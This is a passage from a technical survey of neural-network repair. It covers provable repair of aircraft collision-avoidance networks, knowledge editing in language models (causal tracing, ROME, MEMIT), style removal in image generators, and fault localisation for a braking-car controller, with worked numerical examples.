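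### Ten slices of a five-dimensional box

For ACAS Xu, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a network called N2,9, which violates property 8. The property accepts either of two advisories, but a linear program can't express "or", so at each corner they required whichever of the two the original network rated higher. The property also covers a five-dimensional box of inputs, but the available method for listing the linear regions of a network this size worked only in one or two dimensions. They therefore repaired the network on ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices that contained violations.

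The repair took 21.2 seconds and succeeded on all ten slices, but only in the last layer, because the linear programs for the other layers had no solution. The repaired network remained correct on all 5,466 further points that the original network got right. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside the repaired slices. Fine-tuning corrected slightly more of these violations (5,250) but introduced errors on 650 of the points that the original network got right. It ran for 78 minutes without getting all of its own repair examples right.

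N2,9 still violates property 8 after the repair, with 290 violations remaining. The proof covers almost none of the inputs to which the property applies, because a flat slice has no volume in a five-dimensional box. The evidence for the rest of the box comes from testing, as with the search methods.

### A patch for one region

REASSURE is Fu and Li's method for building patches like the one in the introduction. It starts from a failing input and works out the linear region that contains it. Each neuron contributes one inequality, which depends on whether the neuron is active. Their HCAS network gives 125 inequalities, but on average only 3.28 of them form the region's border. A linear program then finds the smallest linear correction p(x) that makes every output in the region acceptable.

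The same inequalities define the gate, the small support network that confines the correction to the region. For each inequality, let s be the slack, which is positive if the input satisfies the inequality and negative if it doesn't. One pair of ReLU neurons computes

g(s) = max(0, γs + 1) − max(0, γs),

which is 1 when s is at least 0, falls in a straight line as s becomes negative, and reaches 0 at s = −1/γ. The number γ sets how steep the fall is. For n inequalities, the gate is

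G = max(0, g(s₁) + … + g(sₙ) − n + 1).

It equals 1 inside the region and 0 at any point that misses one of the inequalities by 1/γ or more. The patch combines the gate with the correction:

h = max(0, p + KG − K) − max(0, −p + KG − K),

where K is at least as large as the largest correction. When G is 1, the K terms cancel and h equals p. When G is 0, both parts are 0.

In the two-input example from the introduction, the output had to stay between 0 and 2, and the correction was minus a third of the network's function in the faulty region. With γ = 10 and K = 1, the patch has these effects:

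| Input | Position | Gate | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | Inside the region | 1 | 2.60 | 1.73 |
| (0.49, 1) | Just outside | 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.20 |
| (0.4, 1) | Farther outside | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The middle row shows that the patch changes some outputs that were already correct. This happens because the gate falls gradually from 1 to 0, since a sudden drop would make the output jump. Fu and Li prove that, with a large enough γ, a neighbouring region that met the requirement still meets it, and regions that don't touch the patched one don't change. They also prove that the repaired network always meets the requirement (soundness) and that the method finds a patch for any faulty input (completeness).

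Fu and Li compared REASSURE with the two-channel method on an HCAS network that had 87 faulty regions, and both methods repaired all of them. REASSURE took 2.5 seconds and lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%. The two-channel method took 26 seconds, mostly to list the corners of the regions, and lowered accuracy to 85.6%. They also checked 79 correct regions in the mirror-image situation, with the intruder approaching from the right. REASSURE broke none of them. The two-channel method broke none when it repaired all 87 faulty regions, but broke 4% to 8% when it repaired fewer.

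However, each patch adds about 66 parameters, so 87 patches add roughly 5,700 to a network that began with about 3,000. Running time is polynomial in the number of faulty regions, but that number can grow very quickly with the network's size and number of inputs. A corrected output can also meet the requirement and still perform poorly. On controllers for assistive devices, *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) found that REASSURE satisfied the constraints but significantly reduced performance inside the repaired regions. The linear program searches for a small correction within the limits but doesn't measure how well the device works.

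### Keeping the original architecture

Two-channel networks and patched networks need software that can run their unusual structure. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, change only the existing weights and biases. Their method keeps the problem linear by requiring each neuron to stay on the same side of zero throughout the region under repair. The linear program can then change the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones.

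These conditions also force the network to be linear across the whole region, which is why checking the corners is enough. In one of their examples, the output must lie between 0 and 0.4 for inputs from 1.5 to 3. Correcting only the two ends gives a network that computes

0.366x − 0.5 · max(0, x − 2) − 0.2

on this range. Its output is 0.35 at one end and 0.40 at the other, but it peaks at 0.53 at x = 2, where a neuron switches on. Tao and colleagues first move that switching point to x = 3, so that the range contains no bend, and then correct the ends. The result is 0.2x − 0.2, which rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.4.

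The method needs only the corners of the region, not a list of the linear pieces inside it, so it isn't restricted to two-dimensional slices. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners. However, the method may fail to find a repair that exists, because its extra conditions are stricter than the requirement itself. The repaired network also can't bend anywhere inside the region, even where the bends were useful. Tao and colleagues report that their method was more efficient and generalised better than both earlier methods on ACAS Xu and image networks. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, later extended provable repair to transformers that classify images.

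Another way to cover a whole region is to compute bounds on the outputs instead of following every linear piece. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to make a network give the same decision to people who differ only in attributes such as gender or age. The method computes ranges that cover the values of the neurons just before the last layer for everyone similar to a given person, and trains the network to narrow those ranges. A solver then finds a change to the last layer that guarantees a consistent decision within each group of similar people.

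Bounds can be much wider than the range of real outputs. In an example from Ma and colleagues, one neuron receives x₁ + 6x₂ and another receives x₁ − 6x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Either neuron can reach 14, so simple bounds allow both to reach 14 at once. This is impossible because their sum is 2x₁, which is at most 16. A solver working from such bounds would change the network more than necessary, so Ma and colleagues tighten the bounds by keeping them as formulas in the inputs for longer. On average, their repairs removed 93% of the unfairness measured over the entire input space, compared with 73% for the best earlier method.

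### Retraining until no unsafe output remains

Yang and colleagues obtain a guarantee for complete ACAS Xu properties by combining ordinary training with exact verification. Their program computes the exact set of outputs the network can produce from a property's whole box of inputs. It splits the box along the borders of the network's linear regions. The network maps each piece to a polytope of outputs, and these polytopes together make up the full set. The program then finds the unsafe part of each polytope and traces it back to the inputs responsible.

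The program then uses the corners of the unsafe pieces as training examples. For each unsafe output, it finds the nearest safe output, just across the boundary, and training reduces the distance between the two. After 200 passes of training, the program computes the reachable outputs again. It stops when none is unsafe, or after 100 rounds. Training could in principle keep failing, so the network is proven safe only if the last check finds no unsafe outputs.

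How well the repair preserves the network's other behaviour is harder to measure, because the training data is not public. Yang and colleagues drew 5,000 random test inputs and treated the original network's answers as correct, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the network before repair. They tested a plain version of their method and a "minimal" version that also trains on 10,000 of the original network's answers. They compared both with ART, which also retrains networks to meet safety properties but uses over-approximated outputs instead of exact ones.

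| Method | Networks repaired | Average agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 33 of 35 | 94.87% | 88.74% |
| ART with refinement | 35 of 35 | 96.23% | 90.38% |
| Yang and colleagues, plain | 35 of 35 | 99.74% | 98.66% |
| Yang and colleagues, minimal | 35 of 35 | 99.83% | 99.38% |

The small advantage of the minimal version may not mean much, since Yang and colleagues tried six settings for each network and kept the best. The larger difference from ART is easier to explain, because training with over-approximated outputs can change a network to correct a fault it doesn't have. In one network, ART greatly changed the outputs covered by two properties that the network already satisfied.

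Exactness makes the running time unpredictable. Repair took between 7 seconds and 4 minutes for 33 of the networks, averaging 66 seconds. The other two, whose properties cover large boxes of inputs, took one hour and two hours, while ART needed about a minute and a half at most. The one-hour repair was of N2,9, which Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired in 21 seconds, but Yang and colleagues proved property 8 for the whole five-dimensional box, not just for ten slices.

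They also repaired networks trained by reinforcement learning to land a simulated rocket on a moving barge. Each network takes the rocket's position, speed, tilt and last action as input, and controls the side thrusters and the main engine's power and angle. Two properties apply when the rocket leans 6 to 20 degrees to one side and isn't turning back. The network must then angle the main engine or fire the side thrusters to stop the rocket from tipping further.

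Here the nearest safe action might not be a good one, because its effect on the landing comes later. The program therefore starts a simulated landing from each unsafe corner state, penalises unsafe actions and lets the network learn from the whole attempt. All 15 repairs of three faulty networks ended with both properties proved, after 5 to 44 minutes. The average reward rose in 11 cases and fell in four, by as much as 16.5%, though Yang and colleagues call the losses trivial. The simulation helped the networks keep their landing skill. The proof covers only the choice of action in the specified states, so it doesn't show that the rocket lands, or even that it stops tipping.

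### What the properties leave out

The same limit applies to ACAS Xu, where some properties barely constrain even the advisory. Property 2 accounts for most of the known violations, and *A Robust Optimisation Perspective* found 34 networks to repair for it. For a range of encounters, the property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score. Because the network outputs the advisory with the lowest score, this only prevents "clear of conflict" from being ranked last. A network can satisfy the property while outputting any of the five advisories.

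Even a property that specifies the advisory, such as "strong right" for an intruder approaching from the left, applies to only one moment at a time. An aircraft that follows the advice soon reaches a state outside the property's region. The network might then advise "strong left", which would take the aircraft back to where it was, and the two advisories could alternate without violating the property while the intruder came closer. The next advisory may also come from a different network, because the previous advisory helps determine which of the 45 runs, and a proof about one network does not cover the others.

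None of these repairs accounted for how quickly an aircraft turns, how long it takes to respond or what the intruder does. Proofs that include the motion of the plant exist for simpler systems, such as cruise control and docking. For ACAS Xu, the repair methods prove only that a network's scores meet the stated conditions, not that an aircraft following the network's advice will avoid the intruder.

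## Language and image generators: does finding the responsible part tell you where to edit?

A language model can output false or outdated information, and an image generator can produce images in an artist's style that the generator's owner wants removed. Researchers who repair language models usually call the task knowledge editing. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle), and an edit replaces the object.

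A classifier gives one label per image, but people can ask a language model about the same fact in many ways, so a good edit has to work for other wordings of the prompt. It also has to leave the model's answers about similar subjects unchanged. If an edit meant to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris also makes it place every other Seattle landmark there, the edit has caused many new errors.

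The standard test set, CounterFact, consists of false facts for researchers to insert, chosen because the model is unlikely to output them already. These experiments therefore measure how well a method changes an answer, not how well it finds the cause of a mistake the model already makes. Localisation also differs, because the main method for language models looks for where the model retrieves a fact it gets right, whereas a suspiciousness score compares failing runs with passing ones.

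### Causal tracing

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a vector called its hidden state. Each layer adds the outputs of an attention block and a feed-forward block to that vector. The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state of the last token.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt:

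1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the program records every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the program adds the same noise but puts back one recorded state, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carries information about the answer.

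A common way to score the state is the share of the lost probability that it recovers:

tracing effect = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted).

For a similar prompt, the clean and corrupted probabilities were 0.923 and 0.001. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5.

Meng et al. traced 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They inferred that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

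### The ROME edit

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) tests this idea by changing one matrix W in one of those blocks. It treats W as a memory that turns a key k into a value v = Wk. The key k* for the Space Needle is the vector that W receives at the subject's last token, averaged over several preceding texts. Gradient descent then finds a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. A single formula writes the new pair into the matrix:

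W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. The new matrix returns exactly v* for k*, and among all matrices that do so, it has the smallest sum of squared changes to the outputs for the existing keys.

Suppose a two-dimensional memory holds ten facts. Nine have the key (1, 0), one has the key (0, 1), and W returns every key unchanged. The edit should make the key (1, 1) return (2, 1). C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so C⁻¹k* = (1/9, 1) and Λ = (0.9, 0). The edit adds 0.1 and 0.9 to the top row of W. The last column shows an edit that does not use C and adds 0.5 to both entries in that row.

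| Key | Existing facts | Output before | After ROME | After ignoring C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | none | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 9 | (1, 0) | (1.1, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.9, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

ROME's total squared change over the ten facts is 0.9, compared with 2.5 for the other edit. ROME changes the output for the common key less than the other edit does, but changes the output for the rare key more. It can't leave both outputs unchanged, because the new key is the sum of those two keys. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which gives them more room to avoid overlapping but doesn't guarantee that they will.

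ROME's edit is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row. That product can alter every entry of a matrix, so although ROME edits only one layer, it can change many more weights than Arachne, which changes only a few.

MEMIT, a successor, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give its update for each layer as

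Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where K₁ holds the new keys and R the differences between the wanted and current outputs. This formula balances new facts against old ones instead of enforcing the new ones exactly. In the example, the output for (1, 1) would move only from (1, 1) to (1.53, 1). A setting that scales C controls the balance.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns below show how often the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The third shows how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects.

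| Method | Original wording | Other wordings | Similar subjects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME worked best when it edited the middle layers at the subject's last token, close to the location that tracing identified on average. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

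### Hase and colleagues' test

A match between averages doesn't show that tracing finds the best layer for any particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts from the CounterFact dataset that the model completed correctly. ROME and MEMIT usually edit within layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

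The researchers edited each fact at nine different layers, one at a time. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before).

The strength of a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well ROME could change the fact there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most layers. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

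Part of the reason could be that there was little variation in ROME's scores to explain, since its average was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But tracing also did poorly on reworded prompts, where there was more variation to explain. There, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points.

Hase et al. repeated the test with MEMIT and with fine-tuning of one layer or five adjacent layers. They also tried four other editing tasks: erasing a fact, strengthening it, making the model give the answer it gave in the corrupted run, and making it answer correctly despite the noise. Tracing was most informative on the last task, which most resembles it, where it explained an extra 3.2% of the variance in editing success with five-layer fine-tuning. Even on that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing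 the layer by tracing. They reached the same conclusion with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL, with another localisation method, and with a subset of 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing does not tell you which layer to edit. Tracing shows where information about a fact appears during the computation, which need not be where a change would best alter the answer. Because every layer adds to the same running vector, an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to feed-forward blocks and the subject's last token, where ROME works best on average.

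### Replies and later evidence

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) propose a mechanism for the result in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A feed-forward block might contain two numbers. The first is 2 when the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and 0 when it is about the Colosseum, but nothing later in the network uses it. Changing the second could switch the answer from Rome to Paris, but it is 0 for both prompts.

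Copying the Eiffel Tower's value along the diagonal direction (1, 1) into the Colosseum run changes the pair (0, 0) to (1, 1). The second number is now 1, so the model can answer "Paris". The intervention succeeds through a dormant pathway that the model wasn't using for either prompt. Makelov et al. show that each such intervention has an approximately equivalent rank-one edit, so ROME can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

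A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited part was responsible for the behavior. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example in which the best edits at random locations worked as well as adjusting the full model. This fits the image-classifier results, where RepTran and Arachne repaired similar numbers of errors by changing mostly different weights.

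Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, defend localisation but not causal tracing. Tracing measures effects on the final answer, so they argue that it favours parts that read a fact out over parts that look it up. To find the lookup layers in three models, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the hidden states. They then fine-tuned only the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply, training the models to name a different sport for 16 or 64 athletes.

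On multiple-choice questions, which the edit had not used, the edited models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited at other locations. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. About 20% of the overwritten knowledge came back, compared with up to 63% when tracing had chosen the location. However, when the task was to change every player of one sport to golf, edits at most locations worked about equally well.

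These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured whether the edit worked on the original prompt. Location may matter more for whether the old fact can resurface. Finding the lookup layers took considerable manual analysis and, for the athletes, a set of facts with only three possible answers.

In practice, it may be enough to find one good layer to edit in each model. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared the best fixed layer with the best layer for each fact, in three models and on five datasets. The fixed layer was usually nearly as good, although on one dataset it reached 85.4% with Gemma3-12B, against 93.0% for the best layer per fact. The position of the good layers varied between models but mostly stayed the same across datasets.

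Datta and colleagues estimate this layer from gradients on a sample of edits. In GPT-2 XL, editing it gave overall scores that averaged 1.9% higher than editing the layer identified by tracing. How much the choice of layer matters depends on the model. In LLaMA2-7B, edits to random layers changed 95.8% of answers, compared with 96.3% for the selected layer. In Gemma3-12B, random layers gave 82.0% and the selected layer 95.4%.

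Other work finds some use for tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to models that process speech worked better at layers with stronger tracing effects. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested a version of Gemma3 that also takes images. Editing the traced layers scored 75.0% on a demanding generalisation test, compared with 70.9% for the last three layers. The last three layers are a weak comparison, though, because the better edits in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL were at much earlier layers.

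Park and Jo found that tracing matched the best layers to edit more closely in some models than in others, and they chose their layers by trying them. Tracing can also give different layers for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the sentence. Tracing can suggest a region of the network to try, but it is a poor guide to which layer to edit for a single fact.

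### How edits hold up in use

Many editing tests use teacher forcing. They give the model the question and the correct answer together and check its prediction for each answer token (*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, 2026). Suppose an edit should make a model say that Lionel Messi plays for "Inter Miami". The test supplies "Inter" before it checks "Miami", even if the model would have started with another word. In ordinary use, one wrong token can lead to more. When *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) switched from teacher forcing to free generation, every method scored lower, and the weaker methods dropped the most.

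Park and Jo compared two ordinary models, LLaMA and Qwen, with two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, by scoring free generation for answers of one to four tokens. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. The table shows the share of MEMIT edits after which the model generated the whole new answer.

| Answer length | LLaMA | Qwen | LLaDA | Dream |
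|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 98% | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| 2 tokens | 95% | 99% | 60% | 88% |
| 3 tokens | 92% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| 4 tokens | 89% | 95% | 27% | 34% |

The diffusion models did badly because MEMIT had computed each edit with every answer position blank. The calculation did not cover the model's state after it fills in the first token. In LLaDA, filling in one correct token made at least one remaining token wrong in 33% to 53% of the cases where all had been right before. Including partly filled answers in the calculation raised success on four-token answers to 73% in LLaDA and 80% in Dream.

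This problem is harder for controllers than for text, where the researchers could list the partly filled answers in advance and knew the right token for every blank.

The evidence on successive edits is less detailed. Repeated ROME edits can make a model unstable, and the R-ROME variant addresses this by computing the keys more consistently. Datta and colleagues found that the layer they selected kept its advantage over the traced layer through a series of edits. Guo and colleagues found that changing 64 facts in four batches of 16 was slightly more robust on multiple-choice questions than changing facts in a single batch, but four batches are few compared with years of corrections to a model.

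A clearer weakness is that edits often don't carry over to related facts. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also say that a visitor needs to fly to France. Datta and colleagues report a portability score for such consequences. On one dataset, their edits changed 95% to 99% of the targeted answers, but portability was only 48% to 60%. On another, with GPT-2 XL, it was 27%. An edit can fail even when the same fact is stated in reverse. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

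### Removing a style from an image generator

Most text-to-image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers feed those vectors into the network that removes the noise. Each cross-attention layer has a key matrix and a value matrix that transform the vectors.

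*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) first identifies the few cross-attention layers that control a style, an object or a fact. Its editing method, LocoEdit, then changes the two matrices in those layers only. To remove Van Gogh's style, it makes "A house in the style of Van Gogh" produce the same effect there as "A house in the style of a painting". With a single λ for simplicity, the new key matrix is

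W′ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹(XᵀY + λW),

where X holds the vectors for the original prompt, Y the outputs wanted for the replacement prompt, and W the old matrix. The number λ controls how strongly the formula holds the new matrix to the old one. For a single weight of 1 and an input of 2, the old output is 2. If the wanted output is 4, λ = 1 gives a new weight of (8 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 1.8 and an output of 3.6. With λ = 4, the weight is 1.5 and the output 3.

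The paper evaluates the edits with CLIP scores, which measure how well a picture matches a text. Scores fell for removed styles and objects and rose for updated facts, as intended. This shows that the edits worked, but given Hase and colleagues' results, showing that the localisation mattered would require a comparison with edits at other layers.

The number of layers to change depends on which part of the generator one edits. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) used causal tracing to find that different components of the noise-removing network often handled different visual attributes, while the text encoder had only one causal state. A formula-based edit there took less than a second, about 1,000 times faster than existing fine-tuning methods, with comparable results. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025)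 likewise traced control of words inside pictures, such as the text on a sign, to a small subset of attention layers.

### Tracing reasoning failures to training text

In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) use training text to repair failures in long reasoning, where there is no single fact to replace. To find where the reasoning goes wrong, they take a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems and collect phrases that appear mostly in its failed attempts. For OLMo2-1B, a small open model, one such phrase on school mathematics problems was "Let's recheck", and only 5.6% of the attempts that contained it succeeded.

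They then search the public training text of the OLMo2 models for these phrases and extract the passages around them, about 35 million tokens in total. They train the original model on these passages, then repeat the same reinforcement learning. They train a control model on the same amount of text, retrieved with neutral phrases such as "step 1".

The targeted text gave better results than the control text in 10 of 11 settings. In the clearest case, accuracy was 38.2% with targeted text, 36.2% with the control and 37.4% with no extra text, so targeted text added less than a point over no extra text. More text did not help, and one billion retrieved tokens cut the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3-4B, by 19 points before reinforcement learning.

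The repair worked better for specific skills than for habits. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 0% to 49.9% on attempts containing "the inverse of A", but only from 5.6% to 6.3% on those containing "Let's recheck". OLMo2's training text already included tens of thousands of documents with a typical phrase for such a habit, and Wang and Chen suggest that the model had not learned what to do after writing it. The control text also raised success after the marked phrases by a similar amount, so they don't attribute the whole gain to repairing those points of failure.

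### A right answer to aim for

All these repairs need somebody to identify a wrong output and supply the right one, which is usually possible here, as it is for image classifiers. ROME needs the new answer to compute v*, LocoEdit needs a replacement prompt, and Wang and Chen need an answer key to separate failed attempts from successful ones. The right output is harder to specify when it is a movement, even for robot models built on language models.

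## A braking car: why a faulty action is hard to identify and to correct

A car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Ten times a second, a neural network reads the gap and the speed and sets the brakes, which can slow the car by at most 5 m/s every second. In one test run, the network starts full braking 30 m from the obstacle and the car crashes. The run clearly failed, but it is much harder to say which action was wrong.

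### The last moment to brake

At full braking, the car takes 20/5 = 4 seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is 10 m/s, so it travels 40 m. In general, a car with speed v and maximum braking a needs a distance of

v² / 2a,

which is 400/10 = 40 m here. Braking over only 30 m lowers v² by 2 × 5 × 30 = 300, from 400 to 100, so the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

The car went from 40 m to 30 m at full speed in half a second, or five decisions, then slowed from 20 to 10 m/s over 2 seconds, or 20 decisions. The last moment when braking could have prevented the crash was therefore about 25 decisions before it. In this table, the margin is the gap minus the stopping distance.

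| Time before the crash | Gap | Speed | Stopping distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 50 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 10 m |
| 2.5 s | 40 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 0 m |
| 2.0 s (braking starts) | 30 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | −10 m |
| 1.0 s | 12.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | −10 m |
| 0 s | 0 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | −10 m |

Full braking shortens the gap and the stopping distance at the same rate, so the margin between them stays constant. A car with a negative margin will therefore crash whatever the network does next. These states form the losing set. If touching the obstacle counts as a crash, the losing set for this car contains every state with a gap of v²/10 or less. Kresse and colleagues use the same formula for a cruise controller, with the speed measured relative to the car ahead.

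For other systems, the losing set is defined using controlled invariant sets. A set of safe states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some available action keeps the system safe until the next decision and leaves it inside the set. The largest such set contains every state from which the system can stay safe forever, and the losing set contains all other states. A state can therefore be losing before anything unsafe has happened. For example, the car is already in a losing state two seconds before the crash, when it still has 30 m of empty road in front of it.

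### No correct label for a single action

At 60 m and 20 m/s, full braking, gentle braking and coasting are all safe, so the car has no single correct action. At 41 m, coasting for one more decision would put the car in the losing set, but braking at half strength would not. At 30 m, every action leads to a crash, though full braking is the least bad.

The specification takes the place of labels, but it gives only one result for a run that may contain hundreds of decisions. *SpectAcle* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can check whether the car keeps the required distance throughout a run, but not whether a given acceleration command is correct.

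Knowing the losing set would allow a finer test, which accepts an action if it keeps the car safe and out of that set. This test rules out bad actions but doesn't choose among the rest. It also depends on a formula like v²/2a, which most systems lack. Methods that prove repaired cruise-control and docking controllers safe may therefore have to work out parts of the losing set as they go.

### Which decision caused the crash?

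Suppose the network first detected the obstacle at 100 m, coasted for 35 decisions, and then braked fully. Each decision to coast reduced the margin by 2 m, so it fell from 60 m to −10 m before the car braked.

Changing only one of the 35 decisions to full braking would not have prevented the crash. Changing the first would help most, because the car would then cover the rest of the distance more slowly, but it would still hit the obstacle at 7.9 m/s. Full braking in either the first three decisions or the last six would have prevented the crash. Several groups of changes would each correct the run, and no single decision is responsible for the failure. A search that tests one change at a time and keeps only those that turn a fail into a pass would find nothing.

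The final 20 decisions before the crash were all full braking, the best action available. A method that blames every action in a failing run would count these decisions against the weights that produced them. One version of *SpectAcle* counts decisions more heavily the closer they are to the violation, which would put even more of the blame on the braking in this example. Experiments have to test how well such scoring works over whole sequences, and the main ones use car, engine and water-tank controllers.

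### The same network on a wet road

If the network starts full braking 45 m from the obstacle, the car stops with 5 m to spare on a dry road. On a wet road, where the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. The network has the same weights and gives the same output for each input in both cases, so inspecting it alone can't reveal whether it is faulty. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, call this problem non-modularity, meaning that engineers can judge the controller only as part of the whole system.

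Even a network's average error can be a misleading guide. In many robots, the network outputs a target position, and a simple feedback controller turns it into a force. The force increases with the distance from the target, by a factor called stiffness, and decreases with speed, by a factor called damping. *Tune to Learn* (2026) reports that networks with higher training loss often perform better once they control the robot. For a single joint with random errors in the targets, Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, gives the long-run variance of the position error as

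σ² × stiffness / (2 × damping),

where σ² measures the size of the network's errors. With a stiffness of 4 and a damping of 1, the variance is 2σ². With a stiffness of 1 and a damping of 2, it is σ²/4. A network in the second robot could make errors twice as large, which multiplies σ² by four, and its variance would still be only half that of the first robot.

### A fix changes the states the network meets

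Suppose a repair makes the network brake earlier and more gently, at 3.3 m/s² from 60 m. The car now passes the 30 m mark at about 14 m/s. With the old network it always arrived there at 20 m/s, so the recorded runs don't show what the network does at 14 m/s. If the network learned in training that a low speed usually means a clear road, it may speed up. The original network already had that fault, but it did no harm because the car never reached the state that triggers it. A repair can therefore expose old faults as well as introduce new ones.

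This limits the use of the passing set. An image classifier's passing set contains the same pictures after the weights change, but a repaired controller could reproduce every recorded action from the old passing runs and still crash, because it no longer visits only the recorded states. The starting states of those runs remain useful tests, but every change to the network requires running the whole system again from each of them.

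Robots that learn by copying an expert have the same difficulty. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how small errors move a robot into states that are rare in the expert's demonstrations, where it makes further errors. A standard remedy, DAgger, runs the trained network, has the expert label each visited state with the correct action, adds these labels to the training data and retrains the network. This works when an expert can supply those actions, but many controller repairs have only a specification.

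### One action for every run through a state

A controller without memory always gives the same output in the same state, however the car got there. Suppose the car can also steer, and two failing runs pass through the same state in front of the obstacle. A method that repairs each run separately might choose "steer left" for one and "steer right" for the other. Either choice would save both runs. But a network trained on both targets with the usual squared error will learn their average and drive straight into the obstacle.

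The controllers that Kresse and colleagues repair divide all states into cells and assign one action to each cell. Two failures in different states can therefore fall in the same cell but require different actions. For example, one cell might contain both a state in which the car must brake hard and a state in which it must keep moving to clear a junction.

### How small errors grow

Suppose the repaired network's actions differ slightly from the original's, enough to shift the next state by at most e at each step. Suppose also that the closed loop multiplies any existing difference between the two runs by at most L per step. If d(t) is the difference after t steps, then

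d(t+1) ≤ L · d(t) + e.

Starting from no difference, the total after T steps is at most

e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

When L is exactly 1, the sum is simply Te. The next table shows how much depends on L.

| Growth factor L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5e | 9.95e | 10e |
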